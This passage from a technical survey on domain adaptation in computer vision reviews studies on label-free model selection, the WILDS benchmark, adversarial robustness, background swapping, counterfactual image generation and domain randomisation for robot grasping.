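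When Musgrave and colleagues selected networks using target labels, DANN raised average accuracy over the 12 DomainNet transfers from 50.3% to 57.2%. When they used source accuracy instead, the selected networks matched the source-only model on 11 transfers and were 0.1 points worse on the other. The unadapted network had the highest source accuracy, so this method kept selecting it. MCC with ClassAMI as the validator avoided this problem and reached about 61%, less than a point below its result with target labels.

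The average losses in this study, between 1.7 and 6.3 points, are much smaller than those in the first, partly because each method already had its own validator. Musgrave and colleagues chose these pairings by using target labels to check how well the validators ranked models on the same datasets, so the losses could be larger in a new domain. On the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, which they left out when choosing the pairings, MCC with ClassAMI scored 49.9%, below the source-only model's 57.6%.

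### Selection for brain scans and chest X-rays

A hospital would have to make all these choices at once. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues tested this combined choice in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), using seven transfers between medical datasets. Five used magnetic resonance scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and two used chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. For each transfer, they trained nine adaptation methods at three strengths and saved 50 checkpoints per run, giving 1,350 candidates.

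Their own selection method lets the candidates vote:

1. Each of 13 validators nominates its favourite checkpoint from each adaptation method.
2. For every unlabelled target image, the method averages the class probabilities of all nominated checkpoints and takes the most probable class as a reference label.
3. It compares all 1,350 candidates with these reference labels and selects the one that agrees with them most, giving each class equal importance.

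The hospital then needs to keep only the selected network. Choosing the network with target labels gave an average accuracy of 90.8% over the seven transfers. The vote averaged 84.5%, and the best single validator, the 2022 version of DEV with normalised weights, averaged 81.5%. On the X-rays alone, the vote reached 81.7% and the best single validator 79.6%.

About half of the vote's advantage did not depend on validators. Xiong and colleagues got 83.0% when they built the reference labels by averaging all checkpoints, without any nominations. This suggests that adapted networks often make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the average. But a mistake that most of them share would become part of the reference, and the method would then rank candidates that repeat it higher.

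The vote also takes a lot of computing time. One run on the brain scans took 6 to 15 hours, so training all 27 for one transfer and one data split would take roughly 160 to 400 hours on one graphics processor. The main comparison omits a source-only model, so it does not show how much a hospital would gain over using the original network.

### Testing adaptation on field data

Office and Office-Home contain tidy pictures of everyday objects. The WILDS benchmark, which includes the tumour patches from five hospitals, has more realistic shifts, but its first version offered little for methods that learn from unlabelled data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the benchmark's ten datasets. For the tumour task, these include 600,030 patches from the test hospital, none of which appear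 in the labelled test set.

They compared three families of methods. DANN and CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of the features, try to align the domains. The second family is self-training:

- Pseudo-Label updates the pseudo-labels with every batch.
- FixMatch also updates them with every batch. It predicts the class of a slightly altered image and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered version.
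- Noisy Student first trains a teacher network fully on the labelled images. The teacher labels the new images, a student trains on them, and the student can then become the next teacher.

The third family is self-supervised pretraining. SwAV, which requires no labels, assigns images to clusters and trains the network to put two altered versions of the same image in the same cluster. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with SwAV on the unlabelled images, then fine-tuned it on the labelled source images.

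To choose settings, they used labelled images from another domain, such as a hospital in neither the training set nor the test set. This is fairer than tuning on the target, and a developer with labelled data from several hospitals could do the same. The table shows results in the new domains for the five image datasets. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Tumour patches, accuracy | Land use from satellites, accuracy in worst region | Animals in camera traps, F1 score | Wealth from satellites, correlation | Wheat heads, accuracy |
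|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no augmentation | 70.8% | 33.7% | 30.6 | 0.50 | 50.5% |
| Source-only | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 | 0.49 | – |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9 | 0.36 | – |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9 | 0.33 | – |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 33.7% | 30.3 | – | 42.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0 | 0.30 | – |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1 | 0.42 | 49.3% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0 | 0.45 | – |

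The F1 score combines missed and false detections and weights every species equally. The wealth score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations. Dashes mark combinations that Sagawa and colleagues did not test, mostly because the method did not suit the task.

Adaptation clearly succeeded only on tumour patches and land use, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. SwAV almost eliminated the drop between hospitals, scoring 92.3% on patches from the training hospitals and 91.4% on those from the new one. Its results at the new hospital also varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for the source-only model. DANN scored 13.6 points lower than the source-only model on the same task.

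The gain on land use was much smaller. Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region by 3.0 points. This was about an eighth of the gain from training on the extra images with their true labels, which brought accuracy to 58.7%. For the camera traps, true labels for the extra images raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0, but no method improved the score using the same images without labels. These images came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras, so the methods had no images from the target domain to learn from.

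Faulty implementations probably don't explain the failures, because all the methods except CORAL beat the source-only model when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on a standard transfer from photographs to sketches. FixMatch did very well there but lost 11 points on the tumour patches. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels with every batch from the start of training may be harmful, since Noisy Student uses similar techniques but doesn't generate pseudo-labels until its teacher has finished training. On the text and molecule datasets, no method clearly beat ordinary training on the labelled data.

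### The role of data augmentation

Data augmentation means altering training images at random while keeping their labels. Sagawa and colleagues applied random combinations of colour, contrast and geometric changes, and covered part of each image with a blank square. On the tumour patches, this raised the source-only model's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without any images from the new hospital. The colour changes imitate differences in staining between laboratories, so a developer who knows about these differences can prepare for a new hospital before seeing any of its slides.

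Augmenting the source-only baseline also reduces the measured gain from adaptation. Noisy Student's 86.7% is 15.9 points above the source-only model trained without augmentation, but only 4.7 points above the one trained with it. A paper that used augmentation only for its own method could attribute the whole difference to adaptation.

FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV also rely on altered images during adaptation, so they need changes that leave the correct answer intact. Such changes are easy to find for photographs of animals. For wheat heads, cropping an image can remove some of the objects the network is supposed to find, so Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation on that task, ran Noisy Student without it and did not test FixMatch or SwAV. The wealth task uses satellite images with more than the usual three colour channels and predicts a number instead of a class. Augmentation had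 no effect on this task, and all the adaptation methods they tried lowered the score.

### Large pretrained classifiers

Most of these comparisons used modest-sized networks, and even the 2026 medical study used a ResNet-50 and a similar network. Larger pretrained models may not need their features adapted at all. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on DomainNet in which CLIP clearly beat earlier adaptation methods without any training for the task. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "an image of a dog". Its training images came from the internet and probably included many sketches and paintings, so these domains may not have been new to it.

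Cheng and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained network already separates the classes in both domains, but that a classifier trained on source labels puts the boundaries in the wrong places. To test this, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier with labels from both domains. It was more accurate than current adaptation methods on most transfers. Training it requires target labels, but the result shows that a good boundary often exists in the frozen features.

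Their method, FPS, looks for such a boundary without target labels. It computes the features of all images once, stores them and trains only the final linear layer. A developer can therefore try many settings with little computation, since the large network does not have to run again. The training loss combines the source labels with the two parts of the IM score. It also rewards predictions that stay the same when the features of different image regions are weighted at random. Cheng and colleagues describe the results on Office, Office-Home and VisDA as competitive with advanced methods, with notable gains in some settings.

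To choose settings, FPS measures how far target images lie from the average features of their predicted class. Because the features are frozen, the network cannot lower this distance by moving all images to the same place, the failure that made SND scores misleading. But swapping the names of two classes would not change the distance, so FPS cannot detect that kind of error. As in SHOT, encouraging the network to use all classes evenly can hurt results when some are rare, so Cheng and colleagues give less weight to images in dense parts of the feature space, where they expect the common classes to be.

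Averaging models instead of choosing one can also reduce the selection problem. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) trained several small add-on modules for CLIP or DINOv2 with randomly drawn settings and averaged their outputs. He reports that the average was more accurate than any single module and more robust when the test images differed from the training images. The modules can be merged into one after training. The method needs 2 to 16 labelled images per class, so developers can use it only if they can label a few images. Both papers propose new methods and do not retest existing ones with equal tuning, so they do not show how much DANN or MCC would improve a large pretrained network.

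### Deliberately altered images

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, tested networks adapted on Office against adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a model. Their attack changes the pixels in several small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error, and keeps the total change barely noticeable to a person. This lowered CDAN's accuracy from 88.2% to 34.7% and MCC's from 89.7% to 34.2%.

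The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network also trains on altered images. With true labels, the network can learn the correct answer for both the original and the altered version of an image. Target images have no labels, so Huang and colleagues could only train the network to give the same answer for both versions. If that answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake. Errors on altered images can also distort the predictions for ordinary ones.

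The alternative, DART, separates the two tasks. It first adapts a network in the usual way and freezes it as a teacher. A second network, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's features and predictions on unaltered target images, and to match the teacher's prediction for the original image when given an altered version. The teacher never trains on altered images, so they cannot corrupt its predictions. The table gives averages over the six Office transfers. TRADES is an established variant of adversarial training.

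| Defence | CDAN, ordinary images | CDAN, altered images | MCC, ordinary images | MCC, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 34.7% | 89.7% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial training | 69.9% | 59.1% | 67.8% | 55.9% |
| TRADES | 78.8% | 63.9% | 76.4% | 58.9% |
| DART | 88.0% | 87.4% | 89.0% | 88.1% |

In the transfer from Amazon to webcam images, CDAN with DART scored surprisingly well, with 94.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 94.7% on altered ones. An effective attack should lower accuracy, so this result suggests that the attack was weak against the student. This may be because Huang and colleagues define the altered images by their effect on the adapted classifier, and images designed to fool one network are often less effective against another. They report also testing stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. An attack designed by independent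 researchers specifically for the student network would be a more convincing test.

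## Changing objects and backgrounds to weaken false cues

The adaptation methods so far use images from the target domain. A developer who has none can still change the training images so that the model stops relying on features that are likely to differ elsewhere. For example, photographs of cows usually show grass, so a classifier can learn to label any green field "cow". Grass is then a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not in a new domain. Many spurious cues are in the background, and a developer can weaken them by placing the labelled objects on other backgrounds.

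### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this reliance using ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They separated objects from backgrounds using ImageNet's bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects, and an algorithm that traces outlines. They then made seven altered versions of the photographs and removed badly cut test images by hand.

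The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks. The first was trained on a set of ordinary photographs about four times the size of the sets used for the other two. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Test images | Large ordinary set | Small ordinary set | Small set with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
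| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background, with the object's outline filled in black | 55.8% | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Background, with the object's box filled in black | 34.0% | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Background, with the object's box covered by more background | 43.6% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

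The first network lost 6.4 points of accuracy when objects were pasted onto other backgrounds from their own class, probably because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and similar flaws. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the background as the further drop when the new background came from a random class instead. This drop was 14.3 points for the first network but only 6.0 for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They could not find out why the two differed so much. Training with finer classes or more images explained little of the difference.

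The last row shows that the first network correctly named the class of an absent object 43.6% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from the size of the covered box, which is a clue to the object. A network trained only on objects against plain black, which had never seen a background, still scored about 23% on such images.

In a search for the worst backgrounds, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the model name the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made the model answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. Users would normally see lower error rates, since the first network was still right on 75.6% of objects with randomly chosen backgrounds.

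The background can also be useful evidence. Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. In ordinary test photographs, the network trained on the small set needed the background for a correct answer in about 35% of cases, and the background misled it in only 3%. The 35% figure is probably too high, because it includes every photograph whose object the network got wrong on a random background, and the random background itself may have caused some of those errors.

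The last column of the table shows that discarding this evidence can reduce accuracy. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points but lowered it on the original photographs by nearly 13. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if backgrounds in the target domain will differ from those in the source domain.

### Cut-and-paste training

Recomposed images can also replace manual labelling. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, wanted to train detectors for particular objects, such as one brand of cereal in one person's kitchen. A detector has to find the object and draw a box around it, and nobody has thousands of labelled photographs of a given kitchen. If software pastes the object into a scene, it already knows where the box belongs. Their method has four steps:

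1. Take pictures of each object from many sides against a simple background. They used an existing collection with 600 pictures per object.
2. Cut the object out with a segmentation network, which had learned to separate objects from backgrounds on other items.
3. Paste several objects onto a randomly chosen photograph of a room, at random positions, sizes and angles. Some objects partly cover each other or extend beyond the edge of the picture.
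4. Save the same scene several times, changing only how the edges of the objects blend into the background.

The fourth step deals with the small pixel errors along a pasted object's outline. A detector can learn to look for these errors instead of the object, and it will then do badly on real photographs, which don't have them. Smoothing the edges in one fixed way doesn't solve the problem, since the detector can learn to recognise the smoothing. When the same object appears in the same place with several kinds of edge but the same label, no single kind of edge is a reliable cue.

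Dwibedi and colleagues tested this on images of real kitchens and found that varying the edges helped more than making any one type look natural. They measured mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. The detector scored 65.9 without blending, 68.9 with all the edges blurred, and 58.4 with only Poisson blending, which smooths the edges and also changes the object's lighting. Mixing the types of edge raised the score to 72.4, and repeating each scene with different edges raised it to 73.7.

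They then pasted in other objects that the detector was supposed to ignore. These objects have pasted edges too, so a pasted edge no longer distinguishes the targets. The score rose to 76.2. Overlap between objects was at least as important as blending. Without overlap, the score fell from 73.7 to 63.1.

The finished recipe produced about 6,000 images. The table compares these images with labelled photographs from the first set of kitchens, and includes a test in a second set of kitchens not used for training.

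| Training images | First set of kitchens | Second set of kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 86.3 | 41.9 |
| Pasted images | 76.2 | 36.5 |
| Both | 88.8 | 51.1 |
| A tenth of the real photographs | – | 15.8 |
| A tenth of the real photographs and the pasted images | – | 43.2 |

The second column is the fairer test, because Dwibedi and colleagues chose the blending and other settings based on scores in the first set of kitchens. Pasted images alone were worse than real photographs in both sets. Adding pasted images to the real photographs raised the score by 9.2 points in the new kitchens, compared with 2.5 in the familiar ones. The detector trained on real photographs kept missing objects seen from angles that were rare in its training set, and the pasted images covered those angles. Cut-and-paste training was still in use in 2023, when *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection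 with Multi-View Instance Capture* adopted it as a strong baseline with five popular detectors, including Faster R-CNN, which Dwibedi and colleagues had used.

### Learning where to place an object

Placing objects at random produces many scenes that do little to improve a detector. A network can instead learn where to put the object. In *ST-GAN* (2018), which aims to produce realistic pictures, a generator takes a cut-out object and a background and outputs a geometric transformation that moves and warps the object. A discriminator compares the resulting pictures with real ones, so the generator learns realistic placements, such as furniture standing properly in a room or glasses sitting on a face.

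Tripathi and colleagues (2019) gave the placement network, which they call a synthesiser, the different goal of placing objects in ways that mislead the model being trained. The model then learns from the images that misled it. As it improves, the synthesiser has to find new arrangements that the model gets wrong. Gradient reversal is also adversarial, but its domain classifier supplies a signal about features rather than training images.

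A synthesiser of this kind needs limits. If it can shrink a cup to a few pixels or hide it behind a cupboard, it will cause errors without helping the model learn anything about cups. Even a sensible arrangement that the model often gets wrong may never occur in the target domain.

### Counterfactual Generative Networks

Cut-and-paste training changes an object's surroundings but leaves its surface as it was. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, also vary the surface. Their system draws images from three separate generators, each of which receives a class label and random noise:

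- The shape generator produces a mask m, with values near 1 where the object is and near 0 elsewhere.
- The texture generator produces f, a full image covered with the object's surface, such as fur or bark.
- The background generator produces b, a scene without the object.

A fixed formula combines them at every pixel:

x = m·f + (1 − m)·b

For photographs, all three generators start as copies of BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that can generate images of any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each copy can therefore already produce a complete picture. If the mask were 1 everywhere, the texture generator could produce the whole image and the other two would contribute nothing. Sauer and Geiger use four losses to keep the parts separate.

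1. **Reconstruction.** During training, the three generators receive the same label and noise as an unchanged BigGAN, and the combined image has to resemble BigGAN's picture.
2. **Shape.** Each mask value carries a penalty for being undecided, equal to its entropy. A value of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a value of 0.99 costs only 0.08. A second penalty applies if the object fills less than 10% or more than 90% of the image.
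3. **Texture.** The method cuts 36 small patches from the part of the image where the mask is strongest, arranges them in a six-by-six grid and enlarges the grid to full size. The texture image has to resemble this grid, which shows the object's surface but not its outline.
4. **Background.** A network called U2-Net, pretrained to find the most conspicuous object in a picture, examines the background image. The background generator learns to lower its response, so the object shrinks and finally disappears.

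Sauer and Geiger switched off one loss at a time to test whether each was necessary. When they removed either the texture or the background loss, the images looked almost as good as BigGAN's, but the masks collapsed and the parts were no longer separate. With all four losses, the parts stayed separate but the images were less realistic. Their Inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated images are, was 130, compared with 203 for BigGAN.

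### A recombined image and its three labels

After training, each generator can receive a different label. One published example has the shape of a cottontail rabbit, the texture of a cabbage and a valley in the background. Such an image is called counterfactual because it shows how the rabbit would look with a different surface and surroundings.

To see the formula at work, suppose that at some position the cabbage texture has the red, green and blue values (120, 180, 90) and the valley has (90, 130, 200). Inside the rabbit the mask is 1, so the pixel is pure cabbage. Outside, the mask is 0 and the pixel is pure valley. On the edge of an ear, where the mask might be 0.8, the result is

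0.8 × (120, 180, 90) + 0.2 × (90, 130, 200) = (114, 170, 112)

With 1,000 classes for each of the three parts, there are a billion combinations of labels, and different noise gives many versions of each.

The classifier is a ResNet-50 with separate outputs for shape, texture and background. For the example image, the shape output is trained to predict "cottontail rabbit", the texture output "cabbage" and the background output "valley". The texture and background are random with respect to the shape label, so they don't help predict it. Half of each training batch consists of recombined images and half of real photographs. On the photographs, the average of the three outputs is trained to match the true class.

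### Gains on digits and photographs

The first tests used digits with false cues added. In the training images, each class has its own colour, or its own colours or textures for both the digit and the background. In the test images, the colours and textures are random, so only the shape is informative. In these tests, the classifier learned from the shape labels alone.

| Training images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
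|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and generated, without recombination | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and recombined | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The original classifier did no better than guessing in the last two columns. Adding generated images that kept the false cues hardly helped, so the gain came from the recombination, not from having more images. Performance on images with the cues intact fell by at most 2.6 points.

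The gains on photographs were much smaller. Sauer and Geiger compared their classifier with an ordinary one on the tests of Xiao and colleagues.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With recombined images |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.1% | 74.0% |
| Nine broad classes, original photographs | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Background from the same class | 86.2% | 83.4% |
| Background from a random class | 78.9% | 80.1% |

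The difference between the last two rows fell from 7.3 to 3.3 points, mostly because the classifier lost the benefit of a helpful background. Lower accuracy on matching backgrounds accounts for 2.8 points of the 4-point drop, and higher accuracy on random backgrounds accounts for only 1.2. Sauer and Geiger say that their images are not good enough to improve accuracy on ImageNet, and they attribute part of the remaining difference to the gap between generated and real images.

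The method also requires someone to decide in advance which part determines the label. In an appendix, Sauer and Geiger show how to check this decision on the digits with coloured backgrounds. They trained one classifier each on shape, digit colour and background colour, and tested them on three sets in which the colours matched the class 90%, 95% and 100% of the time. The shape classifier scored about 85% on all three, while the background classifier's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.2%. The shape classifier's stable accuracy suggests that shape is the real cause of the label. This check requires labelled data in which the false cue varies in strength, which a single source domain may not have.

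*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that the design's fixed structure does not extend to images with an unknown number of underlying factors. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adds that generators based on BigGAN can take a lot of computation to train. Sauer and Geiger needed 12 hours on one ordinary graphics card because they started from pretrained networks, but a developer working with X-rays or tissue slides would first need a generator as capable as BigGAN for those images.

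### Swapping backgrounds automatically

A method from June 2026 returns to cutting and pasting real images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, call it AutoBackSwap. It works in three steps:

1. **Mask.** A person marks the object in a few hundred training images by selecting squares on a 16-by-16 grid. A small network learns from these examples and marks all the other images. It uses two thresholds, one chosen to keep background out of the cut-out object, and the other to leave no part of the object in the background.
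2. **Infill.** A pretrained generative network, AOT-GAN, fills the hole that the object leaves behind.
3. **Paste.** During training, the method repeatedly picks an object, rotates, resizes and moves it, and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The image keeps the object's label.

The main test was Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in front of water or land. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the bird matches the background, so a classifier can do well using only the background. Marking 287 of these images took one person a little over four hours.

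In its general form, the algorithm needs a background label for every training image, here "water" or "land". It first picks one of these types with equal probability and then a background of that type, so each kind of bird appears equally often with both. Such labels are often missing, and Roder and Schweighofer replaced them with the class of the bird originally in the picture. This works well exactly when the false cue is strong, because a background taken from a waterbird image then almost always shows water. On Waterbirds, the substitute lowered the worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background) only slightly, from 93.8% with true background labels to 93.0%.

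Each method was trained twice, once on all the images and once without the 240 that contradict the false cue, such as landbirds on water. The second case is closer to the situation of a developer whose training data has no such images.

| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | All images, with exceptions | Worst group, without exceptions | All images, without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
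| Ordinary training, heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Group DRO trains the model to do better on the combination of bird and background with the highest loss, and DFR retrains the last layer on data in which the combinations are balanced. Both need examples that contradict the cue, and without them they did worse than ordinary training. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also alters foregrounds and backgrounds, but it uses exact masks for every training image. Heavy augmentation, which includes blending pairs of images and changing colours, made results worse. Augmentation had helped greatly on the tumour patches from different hospitals, where the colour changes imitated the actual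 difference between domains, but on Waterbirds colour changes leave the link between bird and background in place.

The other two benchmarks gave less uniform results. Spawrious contains four dog breeds in six environments, arranged into six tasks. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% on one task, but on the easiest it scored 88.9%, about the same as ordinary training. The pretrained network CLIP, without any training on the dogs, had higher worst-group accuracy than AutoBackSwap on three of the six tasks. On Waterbirds, however, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, so a large pretrained model can still be misled by backgrounds. On a new dataset of four vehicle types in four environments, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training.

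These tests suit the method in two ways. First, none of them uses ordinary photographs of objects in their actual surroundings. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto other photographs, which is how AutoBackSwap makes its own training images, and the dog and vehicle pictures come from image generators. Second, Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the methods partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images. Measuring that accuracy requires background labels, which the training itself does not use.

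### Imperfect masks

Masks that were too small did more harm than masks that were too large when Roder and Schweighofer trained their masking network on deliberately biased labels. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the labels marked every square containing even one pixel of the bird, but it dropped sharply when they marked only squares that the bird filled completely. A mask that is too large carries a rim of the old scenery along with the bird, but most of the picture still changes. If the mask is too small, it cuts off the bird's outline and leaves pieces of the bird in a background that will later receive a different bird and a different label. Coarser grids of eight or four squares per side also lowered worst-group accuracy considerably.

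Masks better than the learned ones would help a little. On the vehicles, exact masks raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

How the hole is filled matters less than removing the object. On Waterbirds, AOT-GAN was only about 2 points better on the worst group than simple substitutes such as the average colour of the background. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned infilling in their test sets because it can put the object back. For example, a network trained on many images of insects on flowers may fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Similarly, the generators of Sauer and Geiger sometimes leave a trace of the original object in the background, such as a dog's snout. The researchers argue that the new object will cover the trace, but it may not if it is smaller or in a different place.

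### Implausible scenes

Pasting objects at random puts cups in mid-air and landbirds in the middle of lakes, but this did surprisingly little harm to detection. Dwibedi and colleagues compared their randomly placed objects with an earlier method that places objects only on suitable surfaces, such as tables. Training on their images gave a score of 76.2, compared with 51.7 for the earlier method. The two methods used different background photographs, so placement may not explain the whole difference. Dwibedi and colleagues believe that a detector mainly uses the area immediately around an object, so only that area has to look realistic.

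Classifiers that use the whole image can lose more accuracy, as the 13-point drop in the experiment of Xiao and colleagues shows. The loss on Waterbirds can't have been large, because AutoBackSwap was right on at least 93% of the images in every combination of bird and background, including birds in their usual surroundings. But Waterbirds is designed to expose reliance on the background, so it reveals little about the benefit of using the background well. A blurred shape at sea is more likely to be a gull than a pigeon, and a classifier that has learned to ignore the sea cannot use that evidence. Roder and Schweighofer also warn that unrealistic training images could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses that their benchmarks would not reveal.

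### Cues inside the object

Swapping backgrounds leaves every cue inside the mask unchanged. If all the waterbirds in a training set came from one camera with a bluish tint, the tint would remain on each bird after the swap, and the classifier could still use it. Roder and Schweighofer state that their method does not address such cues.

A texture generator can remove some false cues. In the coloured-digit test, the false cue was the digit's colour. Giving the digits random colours removed it, which pasting them onto new backgrounds would not have done. This works because a digit's colour has nothing to do with its value. An animal's coat texture, however, is often good evidence of its species, and a classifier that ignores it must rely on the outline alone.

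Dividing the image into object and background does not work for tissue slides. A laboratory's stain colours both the tumour cells and everything around them, so no mask can separate this false cue from the evidence of cancer. The surrounding tissue may also help to show whether cells are cancerous. Sauer and Geiger name medical images as a case where the assumption of a clear foreground fails. A developer would instead have to vary the colours of the whole image, as in the augmentation of the tumour patches.

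## Robots trained on randomised simulated images

Recomposed photographs put an object in new surroundings, but the object keeps the lighting and viewpoint of the original picture. A simulator draws scenes from three-dimensional models, so a developer can also move the lamps and the camera and recolour every surface. It also provides the exact position of every object as a label. These labels are useful in robotics because a robot may need an object's position to within a centimetre or two, and measuring thousands of positions by hand would take far too long.

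Domain randomisation varies the properties of rendered images at random within wide ranges, rather than trying to make the images realistic. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the underlying hypothesis that, with enough variation in the simulated scenes, the real world amounts to one more variation and the network needs no real training images.

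### Locating an object on a table

Their network received one webcam picture of a table and output the coordinates of a particular object's centre. They trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric objects, such as a cone, a cube and a pyramid. The height of the table stayed fixed, because a single camera gives little information about distance. For every training image, they drew the following at random:

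- the position and texture of all objects on the table
- the number and shape of distractors, which are up to ten other objects that the detector should ignore
- the textures of the table, the floor, the background and the robot
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera
- the number of lamps, and their positions, directions and highlights
- the type and amount of noise in the image

Tobin and colleagues used only artificial textures, which software can generate in unlimited numbers. Each was a plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a two-coloured checkerboard. Because the target object's texture was also random, the detector could recognise the object only by its shape and size. An earlier system had used about 200 mostly realistic textures to fly a small drone through corridors, but avoiding walls requires less precision than picking things up.

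The network was a version of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, with smaller final layers. Training minimised the squared distance between predicted and true positions. A low learning rate helped avoid a common failure in which the network placed every object at the centre of the table.

The test used 480 real pictures, 60 per object, taken from 70 to 105 cm away in a room with cables and tape on the floor. Averaged over the eight objects, the error was 1.0 cm when the object was alone, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm when another object partly covered it. The worst result was 3.2 cm, for partly hidden tetrahedra. On simulated images the average error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a gap between the simulated and real domains remained.

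These errors may be slightly too low. Tobin and colleagues tried six combinations of training settings and reported the best network. For some objects, the figure for one condition comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and the figure for another from a network trained from scratch, so they seem to have chosen networks at least partly by their errors on the real test pictures.

A robot then used two of the most reliable detectors to pick up objects from increasingly cluttered tables and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. In a further test with a can of Spam, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, although the distractors were food packages that had not appeared in training.

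### Which variations mattered

Tobin and colleagues removed one kind of variation at a time and trained each network on 20,000 images. The table gives the average error on real pictures in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

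Leaving out distractors made almost no difference for objects on their own but quadrupled the error on cluttered tables. Image noise hardly mattered.

In another test with 10,000 training images, accuracy fell considerably when the scene's textures had fewer than 1,000 distinct versions. With 1,000 versions, a network trained on 10,000 images did about as well as one trained on 1,000 images with new textures in each. At this scale, new textures therefore improved accuracy more than new object positions did.

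A pretrained network was fairly accurate after training on 5,000 rendered images, and it improved with more, up to about 50,000. Tobin and colleagues had expected pretraining on real photographs to be essential, but with enough rendered images, networks trained from scratch did nearly as well. Those networks were trained without any real images, so their results show how well rendered images work on their own.

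### What the ranges must cover

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the training objective as an average over the simulator's settings ξ:

L = mean over ξ drawn from p(ξ) of [mean loss on images rendered with ξ]

The developer chooses the ranges in the distribution p(ξ). These ranges should allow every image that can occur in the real domain, but the distribution needn't match how often each image occurs.

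In Tobin and colleagues' simulation, the range of camera positions could exclude the real one. They placed the simulated camera by hand at roughly the position of the real camera. For each image, they moved it to a random point in a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around this estimated position. Along the box's short side, the camera moved at most 2.5 cm either way. The range covers a real camera 2 cm from the estimated position in that direction, but if the real camera is 4 cm away, no training image shows the scene from its viewpoint, and rendering more images from the same range doesn't help.

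The more properties a developer randomises, the more likely they are to miss the real value of at least one. If they randomise ten independent properties and have a 95% chance of covering the real value of each, the chance of covering all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

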